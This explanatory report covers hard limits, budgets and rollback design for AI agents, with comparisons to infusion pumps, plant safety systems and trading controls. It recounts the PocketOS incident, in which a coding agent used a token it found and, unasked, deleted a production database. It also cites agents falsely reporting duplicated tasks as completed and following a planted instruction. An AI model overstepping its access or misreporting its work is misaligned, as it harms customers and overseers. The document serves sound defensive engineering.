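Many hospitals enforce dose limits in the infusion pump itself. The pump's drug library holds a dose range for each drug. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the nurse has to cancel and start again.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 370,000 infusion starts in one intensive care unit for newborn babies. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, one of them at 29 times the maximum. The pumps also gave 10,168 warnings for doses above a soft maximum. Nurses overrode 79% of these, but cancelled or reprogrammed the infusion in the other 2,093 cases.

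The researchers examined 20 of the hard stops. Fifteen were triggered by real discrepancies, and the other five may have come from nurses who set a high rate to fill the tubing faster. If that sample is typical, about 120 of the 160 stops caught a real error, though nobody knows how many of those errors would have harmed a baby.

Nurses could also avoid the limits. They started 13% of infusions in a basic mode that bypasses the library, partly because the library lacked some of the fluids they used. A nurse can also restart a blocked infusion in that mode. Only 60% of the drugs and fluids in the library had a hard maximum.

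Other studies disagree about how many errors the pumps prevent. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites reductions of 70% and 80% in infusion errors. But *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital-wide survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. The surveyors estimated that stand-alone pumps with drug libraries would have prevented only one of these errors. Such a pump can check a dose against the library's range for the drug, but not against the doctor's order, so morphine at twice the ordered rate may still be within the range. The case for hard limits is therefore strongest for very large overdoses. To catch most smaller ones, a pump needs a link to the electronic order.

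An organisation can test an agent's hard limits before using them, just as a hospital can test its limits on infusion rates. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes 226 test cases for two imaginary babies, including infusion rates two, five and ten times too high. A hard limit at three times the usual rate would stop the fivefold and tenfold errors but let the twofold one through.

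### Safety instrumented systems in plants

A safety instrumented system, which the tower at Texas City lacked, has to be separate from the controls that run the process, because a fault in those controls often creates the danger and must not also disable the protection. IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in process plants.

The standard gives each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how likely the function is to fail when needed.

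| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Share of dangerous events it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Up to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 (rare in process plants) | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Up to 1 in 10,000 |

To choose a level, engineers start from how often the plant will need the function:

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability of failure on demand

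Suppose the ordinary controls would overfill a tank once every five years, and the company accepts an overflow at most once in 1,000 years. The probability of failure can then be at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. For a simple system with one sensor and one valve,

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T is the time between tests. If such a failure occurs once in 50 years, λ is 0.02 a year. Testing once a year gives 0.01, which is not good enough, but testing every six months gives 0.005.

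An agent can weaken this protection without changing the equipment. If it saves money by running the tank closer to full, the plant may need the safety function once a year instead of once every five years, which would raise the expected frequency of an overflow to once in 200 years. The plant should therefore count the trips the agent causes and treat each one as a near miss, even if the safety system worked perfectly.

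IEC 61511 also bars companies from assuming that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years, unless they have built the system to the standard. Companies should not assume a lower rate for a language-model agent without strong evidence.

### The limits compared

| Limit | What it measures | Who sets it | Who may override it | What happens when it trips |
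|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's order and credit limits | Price, size and total value of orders | The broker | In the EU, a designated person, for one trade, after a check by risk staff | The system rejects the order |
| Kill function | Nothing by itself; staff or an alert trigger it | The trading firm | Authorised staff decide when to resume | The system cancels unexecuted orders, but the firm keeps its positions |
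| Exchange price bands | Price against the last five minutes | The exchanges, with SEC approval | No trader | The exchange blocks trades outside the bands and may pause trading |
| Pump's hard dose limit | The dose or rate the nurse enters | Hospital doctors, pharmacists and nurses | Nobody inside the library, but a nurse can use basic mode | The nurse has to cancel and reprogramme |
| Safety instrumented system | Physical conditions such as pressure or level | Engineers, after a study of the hazards | Authorised staff, through a temporary bypass | Equipment moves to its safe state, usually until someone resets it |

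The plant's system measures the physical condition that causes harm, whereas the pump checks only the dose the nurse enters. A dose within the library's range can still stop the breathing of a patient who is unusually sensitive to morphine. A hospital that lets an agent adjust such an infusion therefore needs limits based on both the dose and the patient's breathing.

### Budgets for agents

An instruction to stay within a budget is not a hard limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes prompts that show an agent its remaining budget, which rely on the agent's cooperation, from an external monitor that halts the agent. The monitor adds up what the agent has used after each action, which is adequate for the cost of web searches. It would have to check payments before they go through, since one transfer could exceed the whole budget.

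Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a budget of this kind for loss that nobody can recover. Software outside the agent estimates how much of an action's value would remain lost after every attempt at recovery, using a figure high enough to cover 95% of cases. It allows the action only if

charges so far + charge for this action ≤ budget

One simulation tested a shared budget for fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. A price alert then made all the agents more likely to buy at once. With only the per-order limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance.

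The simulation also included a breaker that halted the agents once observed losses reached $250,000. With instant information, losses ended 3% over the tolerance. With information delayed by a twentieth of the day, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance. A stop triggered by observed losses is therefore a poor substitute for a check before each action.

The budget is reliable only if its estimates are accurate. When the charges were half what they should have been, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. This rose to 59% when the price alert also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%. The second case is realistic because many agents that make the same mistake at once will also try to reverse it at once.

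#### Setting an hourly budget

Suppose a firm gives its agent a budget of $4,000 an hour for unrecoverable loss. A $400 token transfer uses $400 of that budget, because nobody can recall it. A $20,000 purchase of heavily traded shares might use $200, which is 1% of its value. In an hour, the agent could make ten transfers, twenty purchases or some mixture.

The software should apply the hourly budget to the last 60 minutes rather than the clock hour, or the agent could spend $4,000 at 10:59 and another $4,000 at 11:00. The firm also needs a daily cap, because a slow fault that stayed just within the hourly budget could cost $96,000 in a day. A hospital can't sensibly convert every risk into dollars, so it might limit the total opioid dose an agent can order for one patient in 24 hours.

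#### Leaving time to notice

A rate limit can keep losses acceptable until someone notices the fault and stops the agent:

maximum rate = acceptable loss / (loss per bad action × time to notice and stop)

In the trading example, each bad order costs $10 to offset. If the firm can accept a loss of $10,000 and staff need ten minutes to notice and stop the agent, the firm should allow at most 100 orders a minute. If better monitoring cut that time to one minute, the firm could allow up to 1,000 orders a minute.

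#### Keeping the agent away from the settings

The agent's login must not let it raise or switch off a limit, or open a new account without one. European rules already apply this principle to brokers whose customers send orders straight to an exchange, by allowing only the broker to change the limits. In a plant, an agent may read measurements from the safety system but should have no means of writing to it.

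The firm should place the limit at the broker or the bank, because an agent that can run its own code may be able to bypass a limit built into a tool by contacting the broker directly. All the firm's agents should also share one budget, because separate budgets would offer little protection if many agents took the same action. In recorded tests that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action.

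### The cost of false trips

A limit that is too tight stops good work. In the purchasing simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted. Once the agents had spent the budget, even routine purchases had to wait. Letting an authorised reviewer approve a limited number of extra purchases brought activity after the rush back to 93%. This added $75,000 of exposure, which someone had knowingly accepted.

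When losses are purely financial, a firm can weigh the two kinds of error directly. Raising the total cap in the trading example from $500,000 to $1 million adds $2,500 to the loss from each fault. If the higher cap also avoids ten false stops a year that cost $1,000 each, it is cheaper unless the agent has more than four such faults a year. This calculation would be a poor guide to setting a limit that prevents deaths.

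False trips also lead people to bypass the limit, as when a nurse switches a pump to basic mode. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers, which can show where a limit is too tight. Recording why the software stopped also helps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, lists reasons such as an exhausted budget, missing evidence and a failed check. Someone deciding whether to restart the agent would treat these very differently.

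Plants often reduce false trips by using three sensors and tripping only when at least two detect danger. A single faulty sensor then can't shut the plant down or prevent a necessary trip. This works only if the sensors fail independently. Three copies of the same AI model checking a drug order against the same wrong patient record will probably all give the same wrong answer.

### Holding instead of shutting down

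Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish or never starting. For example, if a trading agent buys shares and a limit then blocks all further orders, including the sale of futures that would offset the risk, the firm is fully exposed to a fall in the share price. A better limit blocks orders that increase the firm's risk and allows those that reduce it. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

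In medicine and plant control, holding the present state is often safer than stopping. If an agent that adjusts an infusion to support blood pressure exceeds its limit, the pump should stay at the last approved rate and alert a nurse. A smelter should keep its current on while an operator investigates a fault in the agent that manages its electricity demand.

Holding the system in its current state is dangerous when something is building up. At Texas City, leaving every valve where it was would have kept feeding a tower with no outflow. For each limit, the designer should ask what would happen over the next hour if every valve, pump and order stayed as it was. If nothing dangerous would build up, the system can hold and call a person. Otherwise it has to move to a safe state by itself within the process safety time.

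Sometimes neither choice is safe, as at T2 once the hot reactor had lost its cooling. A limit for such a process has to act earlier, by keeping the heater off until the cooling has passed its checks.

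## Designing rollback for agents

A hard limit can stop a faulty agent, but someone still has to deal with what it has already done. Most of the preparation has to happen before the agent acts, because a value can be restored only if it was saved. A designer can save the earlier state, delay the action to allow time to cancel it, and plan a second action that offsets the first.

### Saving the earlier state

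A program should confirm that it has saved the old version before it lets the agent change anything. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software blocked the agent's edit whenever it could not make a copy.

Undoing an agent's edit by restoring the whole file can erase a colleague's later work, and it did in all eight tests where there was later work to lose. Another program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This protected the later work every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

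An undo command can also remove the wrong change. Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, records each set of changes as a "commit". In one test, an agent made a commit, a colleague made another, and the researchers then told Git to step back one commit. Git removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The log therefore has to identify the agent's own change, because undoing the last change may undo someone else's.

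For a single value, such as a price in a database or a setpoint in a plant, the program can use a simple rule:

if the current value is still the one the agent wrote, restore the saved value; otherwise, call a person

Waghmare and Sufi tested a database command of this kind. It restored the agent's record even when someone had changed a different record, and did nothing when someone had changed the same one.

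### Delaying the action

A dry run calculates what an action would do without carrying it out. A staged action waits until someone releases it. With a hold period, the action goes ahead after a set time unless someone cancels it.

The length of a hold should depend on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose a firm's staff notice half of all wrong payments within an hour and 90% within a day. A one-hour hold would let them cancel half of the wrong payments and a 24-hour hold 90%, but either hold would delay every correct payment too. A day's delay may be fine for a supplier's invoice, but it would defeat the purpose of a market order and endanger a patient who needs an antibiotic for septic shock.

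*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that delays only the actions that need it. The agent can make a refundable booking at once, but the software holds emails and money transfers until the whole task is ready to finish. If information the agent relied on has changed by then, the software abandons the task. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

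This protection works only if someone has classified each action correctly. The agent also receives only a notice that the action is queued, so it can't use the result in its next step. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may go through and the second fail, leaving the task half done.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which those firms depended on. The founder, Crane, posted his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

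The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. When its login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with one command, which took nine seconds. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, although a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

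The volume also held the routine backups, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered all of the customer's data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the routine backups look unavailable on screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the data was restored 30 minutes after the chief executive became involved.

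Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Most of the disruption came from that wait. A rollback plan therefore needs both a backup and the name of someone at the provider who can start a recovery. By the time the newer data came back, PocketOS's customers had been working from the old copy, so overwriting that copy would have erased whatever they had entered since.

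Railway already had a 48-hour hold on deletions made through its dashboard, but the same command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the hold to both routes and also delayed the deletion of backups. An agent will use whichever route its tools and logins allow, so a hold has to cover every route to the action.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had stored a token with far more power than its purpose required where the agent could read it.

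### When the third of four steps fails

Some actions have to take effect at once, so mistakes in them have to be compensated for afterwards. In a saga, as Garcia-Molina and Salem describe it, each step has its own compensating action. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car, then email the customer a confirmation. The flight is fully refundable, the hotel charges $50 to cancel, and the car booking fails.

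1. The software logs that it is about to book the flight, books it and saves the confirmation number, which it would need to cancel.
2. It does the same for the hotel.
3. The car booking fails. The software tries again in case the fault is temporary, then looks for another rental firm. If neither works, it checks that none of its attempts created a booking.
4. It discards the confirmation email, which it was holding until the other steps succeeded.
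5. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one.
6. It tells the customer that there is no trip and that the hotel kept $50.

A cancellation can fail as well. The software should then retry it and, if that doesn't work, hand it to a person along with the confirmation number. The order of the steps also affects how much is lost when one fails. If rental cars are scarce, the agent should try to book the car first, so that there is nothing to cancel if it can't get one.

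#### How well agents compensate

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this procedure. The software records each tool call, so rollback doesn't depend on the agent's model keeping track of its actions. After a failure, the software retries, looks for an alternative and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

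In the researchers' hardest test of the compensation software, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent passed if it cancelled the other two. With the software, it passed two runs out of three. Ordinary agents passed none, even with instructions on how to recover. When the researchers repeated the test with the stronger model GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs, including the compensation software. Three runs are too few to compare the methods precisely, but enough to show that the software can't be relied on unattended.

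The software also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. This is wrong for tools that send an email or give an injection, because their effects can't be undone. A safer design would block such a tool until a person had classified it.

A rollback can carry out far more compensating actions than it needs. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on a rival system that kept replanning, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions on one scheduling problem. If each were a share sale, the rollback could cost more than the original mistake. Compensating actions therefore need their own limits on number and cost.

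Few researchers have built any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6%. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own memory. Ding and colleagues say systems that can undo an outside effect, such as a payment, are rarer still. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products have rollback.

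### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a crash. Restoring one does not undo the agent's outside actions, so an agent restored to a point before it paid a supplier may pay again.

Banks often guard against this by giving each payment a reference number and ignoring repeats. This works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request, but an agent may write a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that transferred money to a simulated bank, crashed and returned to a checkpoint. The agent made up a new reference number each time, and the bank accepted a duplicate transfer in all ten trials. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

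*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a partial remedy that restores the agent's memory and working files to the same point, and reads the steps before that point from a log instead of rerunning them. Any payment the agent made after that point still stands, so the agent also needs to be told about it.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not fix a failure, even when nothing outside the agent has changed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to assess 95 failed runs. By its assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the runs involved research questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that trade or order drugs.

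### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

A payment request that gets no reply can also lead to a duplicate. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment. In the first two cases, the agent can decide correctly whether to retry by checking the account first. In the third, the agent finds no payment and sends a second request, and both payments go through.

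Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, used a simulation with six services to measure how often models duplicate an action when they get no reply. When only the reply was missing, the best models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%. Li also proved that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take, because a request still on its way looks the same to the agent as one that never arrived.

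Waiting works if the delay is short and known. In Li's tests, with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking completed only 84% of tasks without a duplicate or an omission. The average task took 50 simulated minutes.

A stable request identifier worked better. The agent attaches the same identifier to every attempt, and the service carries out only one. When Li made all the services accept identifiers, the share of faulty cases with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining problems came from agents that left the identifier off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

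An identifier prevents duplicates only if the service recognises it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on twelve tasks in which the reply went missing. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding identifiers reduced that to 45%, because the services recognised them in only three of the tasks.

The identifier also has to be based on information that stays the same when the agent retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests calculating it from the agent, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. But if the agent rewords a payment note, the identifier changes. A retry a few minutes later may also fall into a new time period and get a new identifier. It is safer to have the software assign an identifier based on the business purpose, such as "invoice 4471,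 first payment" or "bed 12, morphine, 14:00 dose".

The three remedies fit together in this order:

1. Before the first attempt, the software saves the identifier and the details of the request in a log that survives a crash and that no checkpoint can rewind.
2. It sends the request and logs any reply.
3. After a crash or a missing reply, it reads the log and checks the outside system's own records.
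4. If the action took effect, the software gives the agent the recorded result and does not send the request again.
5. If the outcome is still unclear, it retries with the same identifier, provided that the service recognises it and it has not expired. Otherwise it waits out the known maximum delay or asks a person.

The agent's own report can't replace the check in step 3. In Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

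The best next step also depends on the agent's other tasks, since waiting for one answer may make it miss another deadline. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, gave two models a planning program that recommended whether to check, wait, retry, compensate or continue with other work. The models provably completed 30 of 58 simulated tasks with this advice, compared with nine when they had only the evidence. The program had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which it would not have in real use.

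### Three rollback plans

The plans below apply these methods to a mistaken trade, drug order and plant setting. The figures are illustrative, and each organisation would have to replace them with its own.

| | Share purchase | Morphine order | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 instead of 1,000 | The agent orders 10 mg instead of 1 mg | The AI controller raises the setpoint from 80°C to 84°C |
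| Trigger | The holding differs from the client's instruction by more than 10% | The dose differs from the doctor's entry, a nurse questions it, or the patient's breathing slows | The setpoint or the temperature is more than 2°C from the approved value |
| Person responsible | Duty trader, or a deputy after two minutes | Bedside nurse, with the on-call doctor | Control-room operator, or the shift supervisor |
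| Steps | Block new purchases, cancel open orders, get the true holding from the broker, sell the surplus | Cancel the order and phone the ward. If the patient has had the drug, support breathing, call the emergency team and give naloxone under the hospital's protocol | Block the AI's commands, switch to the previous controller, check that the temperature is falling |
| Time allowed | 15 minutes | Until the injection; after it, breathing support at once and naloxone within minutes | Ten minutes, then the automatic system takes the plant to its safe state |
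| Remaining loss | Trading costs, plus a price move that is typically about $1,700 either way | None before the injection; afterwards pain, hours of monitoring and a risk of brain damage | Up to an hour of product outside its specification |
| Rehearsal | Monthly in the broker's test system, including a cancellation that fails | An order for a dummy patient, to time how long staff take to stop it, and an overdose drill on a mannequin | Quarterly on a simulator, and a planned handover during steady running |

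An order may execute while its cancellation is on its way, so the trading plan should have the trader wait for the broker's confirmation before calculating the surplus. Selling the surplus then depends on finding buyers for 9,000 shares. If trading pauses, the trader can't sell and may have to offset the risk with another investment. The plan should state how large a loss requires the trader to call a senior manager.

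The morphine plan includes a phone call because the nurse may already have the syringe when someone cancels the order. Once she has given the injection, staff should cancel any future doses, keep the record of the dose given and add a note that it was a mistake. They must not restore the patient's record to its earlier state, because that would erase the dose from the chart, and the next nurse might give more morphine to a patient who has already had too much.

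In the plant, restoring the setpoint does not remove the extra heat already in the reactor. Close to a runaway, neither the old setpoint nor the old controller will help, and the safety system has to act without waiting for the operator.

Every plan should also list what has changed since the system was last in the state that staff want to restore. Knight Capital's technicians made the firm's losses worse by returning to old software while customers were still sending new kinds of orders. A rehearsal should therefore include such a change, as well as a step that fails and a responsible person who doesn't answer. If the team takes 25 minutes to complete a 15-minute plan, the organisation has to speed up the plan or restrict what the agent may do.

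### Returning control without a jolt

Switching from an AI controller back to the previous one can disturb the process even if both work correctly. Suppose the AI is holding a reactor's steam valve 62% open, while the previous controller, which has been idle, calculates 37%. If the operator simply switches over, the valve opening drops 25 percentage points at once, and the sudden loss of heat can upset equipment downstream.

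Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which makes the new controller start from the valve's present position. Many plant controllers use a calculation like this:

valve position = gain × (setpoint − temperature) + stored correction

The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The stored correction builds up from past errors. Just before the switch, the control system sets it to

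stored correction = current valve position − gain × (setpoint − temperature)

If the gain is 4% per degree, the approved setpoint is 80°C and the temperature has reached 82°C, the stored correction is 62% − 4% × (80 − 82) = 70%. The controller's first output is then 70% − 8% = 62%, so the valve doesn't move during the switch. The controller then closes the valve gradually because the reactor is too hot.

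An AI that adjusts several valves at once makes this harder, because each valve's correct position may depend on the others. Engineers need to decide in advance which loops to hand back together, and test that combination. They also need a separate trigger for emergencies, because a smooth transfer takes too long when the plant is near a runaway and needs full cooling immediately, even if the sudden change jolts the process.

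The previous controller also has to remain usable. Its settings may no longer suit the process after a change of catalyst, a worn valve or a new feedstock. Running the plant on the old controller for a day every few months would reveal this while the AI can still take over again.
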